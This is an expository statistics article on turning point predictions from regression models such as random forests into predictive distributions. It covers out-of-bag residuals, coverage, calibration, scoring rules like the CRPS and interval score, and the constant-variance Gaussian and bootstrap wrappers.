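# Predictive uncertainty for any regression model: turning point predictions into distributional forecasts

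## Point predictions, predictive distributions and how they are judged

Regression predicts a numerical outcome, such as a price or a crop yield, from a set of inputs. Most regression models are point predictors, which return a single number for each input once fitted. A predictive distribution is more informative because it gives a probability for every range in which the outcome might fall. Some models produce such distributions by design. A wrapper builds one around the output of an ordinary point predictor without changing the learning algorithm.

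Suppose a random forest, a model that averages many decision trees, predicts that a house will sell for 400,000 dollars, and a bank is considering a loan of 360,000 against it. The bank loses money if it has to sell the house for less than the loan. If prices of such houses scatter around the prediction in a bell-shaped (Gaussian) curve, the chance of a sale below 360,000 is about 2% when the standard deviation is 20,000 and about 25% when it is 60,000. The prediction is 400,000 in both cases, so the bank cannot price the loan from the prediction alone.

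Wrappers differ greatly in their mathematics, but how a method arrives at its predictive distributions has no bearing on whether they are accurate. Gressmann, Király and colleagues (2019), in *Probabilistic supervised learning*, argue for treating every method as a black box, training each on the same data and checking its predictive distributions for new cases against what happened.

### Noise, bias and variance

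Write the outcome as

$$Y = m(X) + e,$$

where $X$ is the input (floor area, district, age of the house), $m(x)$ is the true mean outcome among all cases with input $x$, and $e$ is noise with mean zero. Noise means whatever the recorded inputs leave open. Two houses with identical records sell at different prices because one has a damp cellar, and recording the state of the cellar would move some of that variation out of $e$ and into $m$.

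The fitted model $\hat m(x)$ estimates $m(x)$, and it depends on which cases happened to be in the training set. Imagine drawing many training sets of the same size and refitting each time. At a fixed input, the error on a new case is then a sum of three parts:

$$Y - \hat m(x) = e + \{m(x) - E\,\hat m(x)\} + \{E\,\hat m(x) - \hat m(x)\}.$$

Now square both sides and average over training sets and new outcomes. The cross terms vanish, because the new case's noise has mean zero and is independent of the training set, and because the last bracket averages to zero by construction. That leaves

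$$E\big[(Y-\hat m(x))^2 \mid X=x\big] = \underbrace{\sigma^2(x)}_{\text{noise variance}} + \underbrace{\{E\,\hat m(x)-m(x)\}^2}_{\text{squared bias}} + \underbrace{\mathrm{Var}\,\hat m(x)}_{\text{model variance}}.$$

Squared bias and model variance add up to the mean squared model error. Suppose, in thousands of dollars, that prices at $x$ scatter around their mean with a standard deviation of 30, that the forest predicts 20 too low on average, and that refitted forests' predictions have a standard deviation of 10. The expected squared error is 900 + 400 + 100 = 1,400, a typical error of about 37. More training data usually shrinks the 400 and the 100 but doesn't change the 900. A wrapper that uses errors on fresh cases measures all three terms together, while one that uses disagreement among refitted models mostly measures the model variance.

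### Trees, forests and out-of-bag predictions

A regression tree divides the input space into boxes and predicts the mean outcome of the training cases in each box. The algorithm starts with all cases in one node. It tries every input and cut point, keeps the split that leaves the smallest sum of squared deviations from the two new means, and repeats the search inside each part until the nodes are small. A deep tree can follow the data closely, so its bias is low, but its variance is high because changing a few training cases can change the first split and every split below it.

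A random forest's prediction is the plain average of its deep trees' predictions, which has much less variance than a single tree's prediction. To make the trees differ, the algorithm grows each one from its own bootstrap sample of $n$ cases, drawn at random with replacement from the $n$ in the training set (*Applied Causal Inference Powered by ML and AI*, 2024). To vary them further, the standard algorithm considers only a random subset of the inputs for the split at each node.

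The bootstrap has a useful by-product, which Breiman (2001), in *Random Forests*, used for internal estimates of prediction error. A single draw misses a given case with probability $1-1/n$, so all $n$ draws miss it with probability

$$\left(1-\frac1n\right)^n \approx e^{-1} \approx 0.368.$$

The approximation is already good for small samples (0.366 at $n=100$). In a forest of 2,000 trees, roughly 736 were therefore fitted without a particular house. Averaging those trees' predictions gives the house's out-of-bag (OOB) prediction without setting data aside or fitting a second forest. The sale price minus this prediction is the house's OOB residual.

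Ordinary training residuals can't replace OOB residuals. In the extreme case, trees grow until every terminal node holds one distinct house. Each tree that includes the house then reproduces its price exactly, so the full forest's prediction is about 63% the house's own price and 37% its OOB prediction. The training residual is therefore roughly 37% of the OOB residual, and a distribution built from such residuals would be far too narrow. OOB residuals are much closer to the errors on new cases. Zhang, Zimmerman and colleagues (2019), in *Random Forest Prediction Intervals*, identify two remaining differences: each OOB prediction comes from a forest grown on $n-1$ cases instead of $n$, and it uses only about 37% of the trees. Both matter less as the data and the forest grow.

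Averaging does not remove bias. A forest's prediction is a weighted average of training outcomes, so at a peak of the true mean, every case in the average has a lower true mean. Zhang and colleagues simulated data with mean $2\exp(-|x_1|-|x_2|)$, which peaks at zero, and forests predicted too low there. All three kinds of prediction interval they tried contained the outcome too rarely at that point.

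### Intervals and the four kinds of coverage

A prediction interval is a range meant to contain a new outcome with a stated probability. A confidence interval is for a mean, and the two are easy to confuse because software prints both as a number with a margin. In the example above, the forest's predictions vary from one training set to the next with a standard deviation of 10, so a 95% confidence interval for the expected prediction is about ±20. A prediction interval must also account for the noise, so even ignoring bias, its half-width is $1.96\sqrt{900+100}$, or about 62. With unlimited data, the confidence interval would shrink to zero width, but the prediction interval would shrink only to about ±59. Zhang and colleagues note that some published intervals for forests are confidence intervals for the expected forest prediction, which does not even equal $m(x)$ where the forest is biased.

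The claim that an interval "contains the outcome 90% of the time" is ambiguous unless we specify what varies and what stays fixed. Zhang and colleagues distinguish four versions of this claim for an interval $I$ that depends on the input $X$ and the training set $C$.

| Coverage | Definition | What it averages over |
|---|---|---|
| Marginal | $P[Y\in I(X,C)]$ | training sets, inputs and outcomes |
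| Given the training set | $P[Y\in I(X,C)\mid C]$ | inputs and outcomes |
| Given the input | $P[Y\in I(X,C)\mid X=x]$ | training sets and outcomes |
| Given both | $P[Y\in I(X,C)\mid C,\,X=x]$ | outcomes only |

Most guarantees concern marginal coverage. Someone with one dataset who is about to make thousands of predictions cares more about coverage given that training set. The buyer of one particular house would like coverage given both the training set and the input, which is the most demanding of the four types. No method can guarantee coverage at every input without assumptions about the data.

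Marginal and conditional coverage can differ widely. Suppose half the homes in a town are new flats and half are old villas. Prices scatter around an unbiased prediction with a standard deviation of 20 for flats and 60 for villas. An interval of ±77 for every home has marginal coverage of 90%, but it contains nearly every flat's price and only 80% of the villas' prices. Intervals of constant width behaved the same way in simulations by Zhang and colleagues. Their marginal coverage was very close to the intended 90%, but they covered too little at an input where the noise variance was more than twice its average, and too much at one where it was less than 75% of the average.

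### Calibration

The probability integral transform (PIT) tests the whole predictive distribution, whereas an interval tests it at only two points. Let $F$ be the cumulative distribution function of the forecast, so that $F(y)$ is the forecast probability of an outcome at or below $y$. Once the outcome $Y$ is known, the PIT is $Z=F(Y)$. If a house has a Gaussian price forecast with mean 400 and standard deviation 40 and sells at 430, $Z$ is 0.77, so the price is at the 77th percentile of the forecast. If outcomes are draws from their forecast distributions, and these are continuous, one tenth of the $Z$ values should fall in each tenth of the range from 0 to 1, and a histogram of $Z$ over many cases should be flat.

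The shape of a histogram that isn't flat indicates how the forecasts are wrong. In Gaussian examples from *Combining Predictive Distributions* (2011), the histogram is U-shaped, with too many outcomes in the tails, when the forecast standard deviation is three quarters of the correct value, and has a hump in the middle when it is five quarters of the correct value. Nominal 90% intervals from those forecasts would contain about 78% and 96% of outcomes, respectively. A triangular histogram suggests bias.

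A flat PIT histogram means that every interval between two forecast quantiles has the right marginal coverage, but it is a weak check. Gneiting, Balabdaoui and Raftery (2007), in *Probabilistic forecasts, calibration and sharpness*, simulated 10,000 outcomes, each from a Gaussian with standard deviation 1 and a mean $\mu$ that varied from case to case. The ideal forecaster knows $\mu$ and issues that Gaussian. The climatological forecaster ignores $\mu$ and always issues the long-run distribution of outcomes. The unfocused forecaster mixes the right distribution with one shifted up or down by 1. The Hamill forecaster, named after the meteorologist Thomas Hamill, picks at random among forecasts that are too high, too low or too wide. All four PIT histograms were essentially flat.

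| Forecaster | Coverage of 90% interval | Average width | Log score | CRPS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ideal | 90.0% | 3.29 | 1.41 | 0.56 |
| Hamill's | 89.5% | 3.62 | 1.52 | 0.61 |
| Unfocused | 90.1% | 3.68 | 1.53 | 0.63 |
| Climatological | 90.7% | 4.65 | 1.75 | 0.78 |

The four have nearly the same coverage, but they differ in width and in two penalties that assess the whole distribution, the log score and the continuous ranked probability score (CRPS). Gneiting and colleagues conclude that a forecaster should make the distributions as narrow as possible (sharpness) while keeping forecast probabilities in agreement with outcomes (calibration).

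Of the stronger notions of calibration, *Hierarchies of Calibration* (Resin, Yang and Gneiting, 2026) places auto-calibration at the top. It requires that, among all cases that received the same forecast distribution, the outcomes follow that distribution. This is very hard to check with real-valued outcomes, since the same distribution seldom comes up twice. *Trustworthy Predictive Distributions for Tail Events with Semiparametric Diagnostic Transport Maps* (2026) conditions on the input instead and tests whether $Z$ is uniform among cases at $x$. The constant-width forecasts for flats and villas would fail that test, because the distribution of $Z$ would be hump-shaped for the flats and U-shaped for the villas.

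### Scoring rules

Checking only that at least 90% of outcomes fall inside the 90% intervals does not favor narrow intervals over wide ones. When predicting house prices, an interval from zero to a billion dollars would pass for every house. Requiring exactly 90% coverage does not fully solve this, because a forecaster can reach it by giving that useless interval to nine houses in ten and a single point to the tenth.

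The interval score, which goes back to work by Dunsmore and Winkler around 1970 and often bears Winkler's name, puts a price on width. For a central interval from $l$ to $u$ with intended coverage $1-\alpha$, it is

$$S_\alpha(l,u;y) = (u-l) + \frac{2}{\alpha}(l-y)\,\mathbf 1\{y<l\} + \frac{2}{\alpha}(y-u)\,\mathbf 1\{y>u\},$$

and lower is better. At $\alpha=0.1$, each dollar by which the outcome misses the interval costs as much as 20 dollars of width. To see why this gives the right interval, raise the upper end by a small amount $\delta$. The width penalty rises by $\delta$, and the expected penalty for misses falls by $(2/\alpha)\,P(Y>u)\,\delta$. The two balance when $P(Y>u)=\alpha/2$, so the best upper end is the true upper quantile, and the same argument fixes the lower end.

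Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, compared three ways of making 95% intervals on 100,000 forecasts of a series whose spread changes with its current value. One used the true quantiles given the current value, one used a fixed interval from the long-run distribution, and one minimised average width subject to correct marginal coverage. All three covered between 94.9% and 95.1% of outcomes. The width-minimising interval was narrowest, averaging 3.79 against 4.00 for the true quantiles and 5.45 for the fixed interval, but it shrank to a single point when the outcome was most uncertain. Coverage and average width can therefore favour the wrong method, even when reported together. The true quantiles had the best interval score (lower is better), at 9.55 against 10.64 for the width-minimising interval and 16.09 for the fixed interval.

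For whole distributions the corresponding requirement is propriety. A scoring rule is proper if a forecaster who believes in a distribution $Q$ minimises the expected penalty by reporting $Q$, and strictly proper if every other report does worse. (Older papers, Gneiting and Raftery's among them, flip the sign and call high scores good. Waghmare and Ziegel (2025), in *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation*, follow the lower-is-better convention of most recent work.) The log score is $-\log f(y)$, where $f$ is the forecast density. The CRPS compares the cumulative distribution function with a step at the outcome:

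$$\mathrm{CRPS}(F,y)=\int_{-\infty}^{\infty}\big(F(t)-\mathbf 1\{t\ge y\}\big)^2\,dt = E|T-y|-\tfrac12E|T-T'|,$$

with $T$ and $T'$ independent draws from $F$. It has the units of the outcome, and for a forecast that puts all its probability on one number it equals the absolute error, so one can compare a predictive distribution directly with a bare point prediction. The CRPS also ties in with the interval score, a link that *When Stress Tests Miss the Risk* (2026), a paper on financial scenarios, sets out too: it equals $\frac12\int_0^1 \alpha\,S_\alpha\,d\alpha$, where $S_\alpha$ is the score of the forecast's central interval at level $\alpha$. For a Gaussian forecast with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$ the integral has a closed form. Let $z=(y-\mu)/\sigma$, and let $\varphi$ and $\Phi$ be the standard normal density and distribution function. Then

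$$\mathrm{CRPS}=\sigma\left[z\,\{2\Phi(z)-1\}+2\varphi(z)-\frac{1}{\sqrt\pi}\right].$$

Take the forecast with mean 400 and standard deviation 40, and the sale at 430. Here $z=0.75$, $\Phi(z)=0.773$ and $\varphi(z)=0.301$, so the CRPS is $40\,(0.75\times0.547+0.602-0.564)$, or 17.9. The point prediction alone would score its absolute error, 30. The log score is $\log 40+\tfrac12\log 2\pi+z^2/2=4.89$. The 90% interval runs from 334.2 to 465.8 and contains the price, so its score is just its width, 131.6. The same sale gives these scores for a narrower and a wider forecast with the same mean:

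| Standard deviation | 90% interval contains 430? | Interval score | Log score | CRPS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | no | 155.9 | 5.63 | 21.8 |
| 40 | yes | 131.6 | 4.89 | 17.9 |
| 100 | yes | 329.0 | 5.57 | 26.9 |

One sale proves little about a method, and evaluators average scores over many test cases.

The log score and the CRPS rank the two poor forecasts differently, with the wide one slightly ahead on the log score and the narrow one ahead on the CRPS. Waghmare and Ziegel point out that such disagreements persist with unlimited data. Propriety ensures only that the true distribution ranks first; it doesn't determine the order of imperfect ones. Gneiting and Raftery found such a disagreement in 16,015 forecasts of sea-level pressure in the Pacific Northwest. Each forecast was a Gaussian around the mean of five weather-model runs, and its standard deviation was the spread of the five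 runs times a factor $r$. The CRPS was best at $r=1.62$ and the log score at $r=2.41$. In some cases the five runs nearly coincided and the pressure then fell well outside them. The log score penalises such misses so heavily that widening every forecast improves the overall score. They also tried the forecast density at the outcome without the logarithm, which seems a sensible score but is not proper. It was best at $r=0.05$, which makes the forecast almost a point prediction.

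## The oldest method: a Gaussian with constant residual variance

The simplest wrapper adds one number to the fitted model. Predict the outcome, estimate a single standard deviation $s$ for the prediction errors, and issue for every new input $x$ the Gaussian

$$Y \mid X=x \;\sim\; N\big(\hat m(x),\,s^2\big).$$

If a forest predicts 400 (thousand dollars) for a house and $s$ is 40, the 95% prediction interval runs from about 322 to 478. A house predicted at 900 gets an interval of the same width. The mean comes from the model as before, so only $s$ remains to be estimated.

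### From the linear model to any predictor

The recipe comes from linear regression, where the theory is exact. Suppose $Y=x^\top\beta+e$ with independent Gaussian noise of variance $\sigma^2$, and estimate the $p$ coefficients by least squares from $n$ cases whose inputs form the rows of a matrix $\mathbf X$. The error on a new case with input $x_0$ is

$$Y_0-x_0^\top\hat\beta = e_0 + x_0^\top(\beta-\hat\beta).$$

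The two parts are independent, because the new noise played no role in the fit. Their variances are $\sigma^2$ and $\sigma^2h_0$, where $h_0=x_0^\top(\mathbf X^\top\mathbf X)^{-1}x_0$. Since $\sigma$ is unknown, its estimate $\hat\sigma$ takes its place and a quantile of Student's $t$ distribution replaces the Gaussian one:

$$x_0^\top\hat\beta \;\pm\; t_{n-p,\,1-\alpha/2}\;\hat\sigma\sqrt{1+h_0}.$$

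The 1 under the root accounts for the noise, and $h_0$ accounts for the error in the estimated coefficients. $h_0$ averages $p/n$ over the training inputs, so with 10 coefficients and 100 cases it widens a typical interval by about 5%, and by more at inputs far from the centre of the data. With 10,000 cases, the interval is close to $\pm1.96\,\hat\sigma$ everywhere. The constant-variance Gaussian method uses this limiting form with any other predictor in place of the linear fit.

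A forest has no formula like $h_0$, so people usually measure $s$ on cases held out from fitting instead. This $s$ includes the average model error, but not how that error varies from one input to another.

### Which value of s is best

For the forecast above, the expected log score on new cases is

$$\tfrac12\log(2\pi s^2)+\frac{\mathrm{MSE}}{2s^2},\qquad \mathrm{MSE}=E\big[(Y-\hat m(X))^2\big].$$

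Setting the derivative with respect to $s^2$ to zero gives $s^2=\mathrm{MSE}$. Gressmann and colleagues prove a related result in which the forecaster also chooses the mean. The true mean and variance then give the best expected score as long as both are finite, even if the outcome isn't Gaussian. So $s^2=\mathrm{MSE}$ is the best choice among constant-width Gaussians even for skewed outcomes, although every Gaussian may be a poor forecast for them.

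At this optimum the expected log score is $\log s+1.42$, so ranking point predictors by the log score of their constant-width Gaussians is the same as ranking them by mean squared error. Gressmann and colleagues use these forecasts as a baseline that a model of the whole distribution has to beat to justify its extra complexity.

Underestimating $s$ worsens the expected log score more than overestimating it by the same factor. If $s$ is $r$ times the root mean squared error, the score worsens by $\log r+\frac12(r^{-2}-1)$. This is 0.32 when $s$ is twice the root mean squared error and 0.81 when it is half.

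### Why training residuals mislead

In the linear model, training residuals are also too small, but only slightly. Their mean square is on average $\sigma^2(1-p/n)$, so dividing the sum of squares by $n-p$ instead of $n$ removes the bias exactly. For a forest, no equally simple parameter count is known, and the shrinkage is far greater. With fully grown trees, the training residuals are about 0.37 times the OOB residuals, as derived in the previous section.

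An $s$ computed from such residuals is 0.37 times its correct value. A nominal 95% interval then extends only $1.96\times0.368=0.72$ of the correct standard deviation on each side of the prediction, and with Gaussian errors it covers about 53% of new outcomes. The log score worsens by 2.2. Trees with larger terminal nodes fit their training cases less closely, which reduces the shortfall but doesn't remove it.

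Adding trees or data does not help. *Is interpolation benign for random forest regression?* (2022) used four simulated models to measure the relative gap between training outcomes and bootstrapped forests' predictions for the same cases. The quantiles of this gap stayed roughly constant as the sample size or the number of trees grew.

The mistake is easy to make with R's randomForest package. The fitted object stores OOB predictions, but a user who passes the training inputs to the prediction function as new data gets predictions from all the trees. Katz (2007) explained the difference to puzzled users on the R mailing list in *randomForest() for regression produces offset predictions*. Gressmann and colleagues' general algorithm for this baseline also takes its residuals from the training cases, so applying it unchanged to a random forest would cause the same problem.

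### Out-of-bag, cross-validated and held-out estimates

The most direct way to estimate $s$ without the bias of training errors is to fit the model on part of the cases and compute the root mean squared error on the rest. This leaves fewer cases for training, and the estimate is noisy. With $M$ held-out cases and Gaussian errors, the relative standard error of $s$ is about $1/\sqrt{2M}$, which is 10% for 50 cases and 5% for 200. An $s$ that is 10% too small lowers the coverage of a 95% interval to 92%, and one that is 10% too large raises it to 97%.

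$K$-fold cross-validation divides the data into $K$ parts and predicts each part with a model fitted on the others. This gives an error for every case but requires $K$ fits. Each model trains on only a fraction $1-1/K$ of the data, so $s$ is slightly too large for the final model.

For forests, the OOB estimate takes much less computation than cross-validation, which has to grow $K$ times as many trees, and it is often at least as precise (*Understanding Random Forests*, 2014). With enough trees, the OOB error nearly equals the error from leave-one-out cross-validation, which omits one case at a time (Samyak, Bates and colleagues, *Confidence Intervals for the Generalisation Error of Random Forests*, 2022). Most other predictors have no OOB residuals, so their users must choose between cross-validation and held-out data.

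There is some doubt about which error these estimates measure. A user wants the error of the forest in use, but theory for linear regression shows that cross-validation estimates the average error of models fitted to other training sets of the same size. In the simulations Krupkin and Hardin (2023) report in *Prediction Error Estimation in Random Forests*, however, the OOB, cross-validated and held-out estimates were all closer on average to the error of the forest in use than to this average error. Those forests were classifiers with two balanced classes and uncorrelated inputs, so the result may not carry over to $s$ in regression.

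The OOB estimate also has more sampling error than it would if its $n$ residuals were independent. Each case is used both to test the forest and to train it for other cases, so the squared errors are dependent. Samyak and colleagues found that confidence intervals for the error are too narrow when they ignore this dependence, for example in simulations with 110 cases and 1,000 inputs. They derived standard errors that account for it without growing new trees.

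A separate literature estimates the noise variance $\sigma^2$ itself, and its estimators do not suit prediction. Mendez and Lohr (2011), in *Estimating residual variance in random forest regression*, wanted to compare the variability of male and female students' test scores. Termenon (2012), summarising their work, notes that the mean squared prediction error is a good measure for new cases but a biased estimate of the noise variance. The two differ by the mean squared model error. Ramosaj and Pauly (2018), in *Consistent Estimation of Residual Variance with Random Forest Out-Of-Bag Errors*, prove that if the forest converges to the true mean, this difference vanishes and the variance of the OOB residuals converges to $\sigma^2$. The same argument applies to any predictor that converges to the true mean and predicts each case without having trained on it.

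With finite data some model error remains, and one of Mendez and Lohr's estimators is meant to remove it. It adds artificial noise to the OOB predictions to simulate new outcomes, feeds these through the existing trees, and subtracts the mean squared change in the predictions. This subtraction is a mistake for a prediction interval, because predictions for new cases also contain model error. In the house example with noise variance 900, squared bias 400 and model variance 100, an interval built from the noise alone ($s=30$) covers 88% of outcomes, while one built from the total ($s=37.4$) covers 95%.

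### When the interval is valid

Ramosaj (2021), in *Interpretable Machines*, states conditions under which $\hat m(x)\pm1.96\,s$ reaches 95% marginal coverage as the sample grows. The predictor must converge to the true mean, the noise must be Gaussian with the same variance at every input, and $s^2$ must converge to that variance. The proof is short. Divide the error on a new case by $s$:

$$\frac{Y_0-\hat m(X_0)}{s}=\frac{e_0}{s}+\frac{m(X_0)-\hat m(X_0)}{s}.$$

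The second term tends to zero and the first tends to a standard normal variable. If the predictor also converges at the particular input $x_0$, the interval has the right coverage there. Any continuous error distribution whose shape the user knows would also work in place of the Gaussian.

For forests, convergence is the hard condition. Ramosaj relies on a proof by Scornet, Biau and Vert, which assumes that the true mean is a sum of continuous functions, each of a single input. Their theorem requires that $t(\log a)^9/a$ tends to zero, where $a$ is the number of cases sampled for each tree and $t$ is the number of terminal nodes. With a billion cases and only one terminal node, this quantity is still about 700. The theorem describes only the limit, so it can't be used to judge how close the coverage is to 95% with a thousand cases.

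Ramosaj also tackles a smaller problem. Each OOB prediction averages only some of the $M$ trees, and the extra randomness inflates $s^2$. A bound on the inflation leads to the corrected estimate

$$s^2_{\mathrm{corr}}=\left|\,s^2-\frac8M\Big(\max_i \hat m_{\mathrm{OOB}}(X_i)^2+s^2(1+4\log n)\Big)\right|.$$

The correction subtracts a worst case, which can be many times the true inflation. With 500 trees, 1,000 cases, $s^2=1$ and a largest prediction of 2, it removes 0.52, about half the variance. If single trees' predictions for a case have variance 1, averaging the roughly 184 trees that omitted the case adds only 1/184, or 0.5%. Adding a constant to every outcome also changes the correction, because it changes the largest prediction, even though the forest's errors stay the same. Ramosaj therefore proposes averaging the corrected and uncorrected variances.

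Ramosaj's simulation compared the three versions on data with ten inputs and 100, 500 or 1,000 cases. It crossed four true mean functions (linear, polynomial, trigonometric and discontinuous) with five correlation patterns and with normal, $t$, exponential and log-normal errors. The uncorrected interval did well but had a slight tendency to cover too much. The corrected one was narrower and covered less, and the compromise usually fell between them. In small and moderate samples, the uncorrected interval was on average more accurate than one built from the empirical quantiles of the OOB errors, and about as wide.

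For the trigonometric mean, the width axis runs from 5.5 to 8.5. With independent inputs and Gaussian noise, a forecaster who knew the true mean would need an interval about 5.5 wide, so model error accounts for much of the width in the worse settings. Coverage given both the training set and the input varied far more than marginal coverage. Its axis runs from 40% to 100%, a range that also includes weaker competing methods. By this measure, the compromise came closest to 95% on average.

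When the signal variance was three times the noise variance, the corrections made marginal coverage too low. They were also less stable under non-normal errors, because the bound they rely on assumes normality. A large forest with the uncorrected OOB estimate is safer, because adding trees reduces the inflation itself.

Ramosaj also tried the recipe on two boosting methods, which build trees one after another to correct earlier errors. The resulting intervals covered only about 3% of outcomes. The residuals in the paper's general formula come from predictions on the training data, which could explain the low coverage but not the large widths that Ramosaj also reports. The result doesn't show how well the recipe would work for boosting with held-out residuals.

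### One width for two noise levels

Ramosaj's theorem does not cover noise whose variance changes with the input, which is where the method fails most seriously. Suppose the predictor is perfect and the noise is Gaussian, with standard deviation 1 for half the cases and 3 for the other half. The mean squared error is $(1+9)/2=5$, so $s=2.24$ and the 95% interval is $\pm4.38$ for every case.

| | Quiet half | Noisy half | All cases |
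|---|---|---|---|
| Noise standard deviation | 1 | 3 | 2.24 |
| Correct 95% half-width | 1.96 | 5.88 | 3.92 (average) |
| Coverage of ±4.38 | almost 100% | 86% | 93% |
| True chance of falling more than 4 below the prediction | 0.003% | 9.1% | 4.6% |
| Forecast chance of the same event | 3.7% | 3.7% | 3.7% |

The forecast overstates the chance of a large shortfall more than a thousandfold in one half and understates it by more than a factor of two in the other. Few users would suspect this from the overall coverage of 93%. A lender who used the forecast to price loans would charge safe borrowers too much and risky borrowers too little.

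Neither more data nor a better predictor would help in this example. Even the marginal coverage is below 95%, because a mixture of two Gaussians has heavier tails than a single Gaussian with the same variance. Using empirical quantiles of the errors would widen the interval to $\pm4.93$ and restore 95% coverage overall, but the interval would still cover almost 100% of one half and 90% of the other. The remedy is to let the width vary with the input. Knowing the two noise levels exactly would improve the average log score by 0.26 and shorten the average interval.

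### Skewed, heavy-tailed and bounded outcomes

Ramosaj's intervals had close to nominal coverage under non-normal errors, but the study tested only 95% intervals, and coverage at that level is relatively insensitive to non-normality. The next table gives the exact coverage of Gaussian intervals when $s$ equals the true standard deviation and the errors have mean zero.

| Error distribution | 50% interval | 80% interval | 95% interval | 99% interval |
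|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exponential (skewed) | 53.5% | 89.8% | 94.8% | 97.2% |
| $t$ with 3 degrees of freedom (heavy tails) | 67.3% | 88.7% | 95.7% | 97.9% |
| Half with noise 1, half with noise 3 | 62.7% | 82.8% | 92.8% | 97.3% |

With both skewed and heavy-tailed errors, the 95% interval's coverage is within a percentage point of the target, but the 50% and 80% intervals are too wide and the 99% interval is too narrow. A user who checks only the 95% interval would miss the miscalibration at the other levels.

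Coverage also doesn't show which side of the interval the misses fall on. With exponential errors, no outcomes fall below the 95% interval and 5.2% fall above it, instead of 2.5% on each side. If a hospital plans its beds for the upper end of the interval, demand will exceed the plan about twice as often as it should.

When residuals have heavy tails, a Gaussian forecast is most misleading about extreme errors. It gives an error of more than five standard deviations a chance of about one in 1.7 million, while under the $t$ distribution in the table the chance is about one in 300. A handful of such errors can also dominate the estimate of $s$, making it vary considerably from sample to sample. Using a different fixed shape is a partial remedy. Gressmann and colleagues pair squared error with the Gaussian and absolute error with the Laplace distribution, which has a sharper peak and heavier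 tails and takes its scale from the mean absolute error. Their preliminary experiments on four public datasets did not settle whether changing the shape improves the forecasts.

A Gaussian can also give probability to impossible values when the outcome is bounded. If a house has a predicted price of 60 and $s$ is 40, the Gaussian gives a 6.7% chance of a negative price. Moving that probability to a price of exactly zero always improves the CRPS, because no outcome can lie below zero, but it leaves a spike at a price no house will sell for. Cutting off the negative part and rescaling the rest avoids the spike but raises the mean of the forecast from 60 to about 66, so the mean no longer matches the model's prediction.

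### Bias that varies with the input

Forests are biased near peaks and dips of the true mean, and $s^2$ includes the square of that bias as if it were extra noise. This widens the forecast equally for all inputs and in both directions. Suppose the noise has standard deviation 1 everywhere and the model is unbiased for 80% of cases but predicts 2 too low for the rest. Then $s^2=1+0.2\times4=1.8$, and the 95% interval is $\pm2.63$. It covers 94% of cases overall, but 99% of the unbiased group and 74% of the biased group, where nearly all misses lie above the interval.

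Plotting OOB residuals against the predictions, or against individual inputs, can reveal such bias. Plotting them against the outcomes doesn't help, because high outcomes tend to include positive noise, so the residuals would slope upward even if every prediction equaled the true mean.

Correcting the prediction for bias is better than widening every interval. *Bootstrap Bias Corrections for Ensemble Methods* (2015) estimates the bias by resampling residuals and reports that correcting for it can substantially improve regression predictions. The correction takes about as much computation as one additional ensemble. *A Unified Framework for Random Forest Prediction Error Estimation* (Lu and Hardin, 2021) estimates bias and squared error separately for each input.

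### What transforming the outcome repairs

Errors in predicted house prices are often proportional to the price, so a 10% error is as common for a cheap house as for an expensive one. A forest fitted to the logarithm of the price then has errors of roughly constant variance, and the same Gaussian method works on the log scale. If $s=0.3$ on that scale, a house whose predicted log price corresponds to 400 gets a 95% interval from $400e^{-0.588}=222$ to $400e^{0.588}=720$, and one at 100 gets 56 to 180. The intervals widen in proportion to the predicted price, extend further above it than below, and never include negative values.

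Intervals keep exactly the same coverage when transformed back to the original scale, because the logarithm preserves order. On that scale, 400 is the median of the forecast. The mean is $400e^{s^2/2}$, or 418, so a user who reports 400 as the expected price will be too low on average. To compare log scores with those of a forecast made on the original scale, one has to convert the forecast density for $\log Y$ to one for $Y$, which adds $\log y$ to the score.

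Refitting the forest on the log scale changes the point predictor, which a wrapper should leave unchanged. Instead, one can keep the original forest and fit a Gaussian to the log ratios $\log Y_i-\log\hat m_{\mathrm{OOB}}(X_i)$. Their mean is usually not zero, so the forecast must include it as a shift.

A transformation helps only when the variance depends on the level of the outcome. If two districts have the same average price but one has much more varied houses, taking logs doesn't remove that difference. Taking logs can also turn a constant variance into a changing one, because noise with a standard deviation of 20 is 5% of a price of 400 but 50% of a price of 40. The logarithm is also undefined at zero, so it can't be used for outcomes such as daily rainfall unless a separate model handles the zeros.

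### A 2026 verdict from forecasting

The method is still used in forecasting under the name "pre-control limits", a term from industrial quality control. *Beyond Point Forecasts* (Besher, Pathak and colleagues, 2026), a survey of probabilistic methods for time series and spatiotemporal data, defines the limits as the point forecast plus or minus a fixed multiple of the standard deviation of past residuals. With Gaussian errors, a multiple of 1.5 gives about 86% coverage. According to the survey, the method needs very little computation, but it has no coverage guarantee and its intervals cannot adapt their width. It also requires errors of constant variance from a process that does not change over time. Where these assumptions fail, as in epidemic forecasting, the survey describes the intervals as severely miscalibrated, especially for forecasts several steps ahead.

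Suppose each value in a series equals the previous one plus independent Gaussian noise, and the forecaster always predicts the latest value. The standard deviation of the forecast error then grows with the square root of the number of steps ahead. If the forecaster estimates $s$ from one-step errors and uses it at every horizon, a nominal 95% interval covers only 67% of outcomes four steps ahead and 43% twelve steps ahead. Estimating a separate $s$ for each horizon corrects this undercoverage.

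In their survey, Besher and colleagues judge the method more harshly than Ramosaj's results suggest, largely because they consider different conditions. They define the limits with in-sample residuals and apply them to series whose behaviour drifts. Ramosaj used OOB residuals and drew training and test cases independently from one distribution with constant noise variance. A user with a table of independent cases can choose to use OOB residuals, but has to check whether the variance in the data is constant.

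## Bootstrap resampling, from 1979

Unlike the Gaussian method, which assumes a shape for the errors, the bootstrap takes the shape from the data. The statistician Bradley Efron introduced it in 1979 to address the more general problem of how much an estimate, such as a median house price, would vary if someone collected the sample again. The bootstrap treats the sample as the population. Given 100 recorded prices, it draws 100 with replacement, computes their median, and repeats this a thousand times. The spread of the thousand medians approximates the spread across fresh samples.

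Bootstrap procedures for regression differ in what they resample and in which parts of the prediction error they capture. One adds resampled errors to a fixed prediction, another refits the model on resampled cases, and a third refits it on artificial outcomes.

### Resampled errors around a fixed prediction

We fit the model once and compute its errors on held-out cases. For a new input $x$, we draw one of these errors at random and add it to the prediction $\hat m(x)$. Many such draws form a predictive distribution, and its 5th and 95th percentiles give a 90% interval.

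*pintervals* (Randahl, Hjort and Williams, 2026) provides this method in an R package that works with any point predictor. The method assumes that the held-out cases are representative and that the errors are roughly independent, with the same distribution at every input. It drops only the Gaussian method's assumption about the shape of that distribution. Skewed errors therefore produce a lopsided interval, but the interval has the same width for every case.

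Random draws aren't really needed for a single prediction. With enough of them, the result is the list of held-out errors with the prediction added to each, so one can read the percentiles directly from that list.

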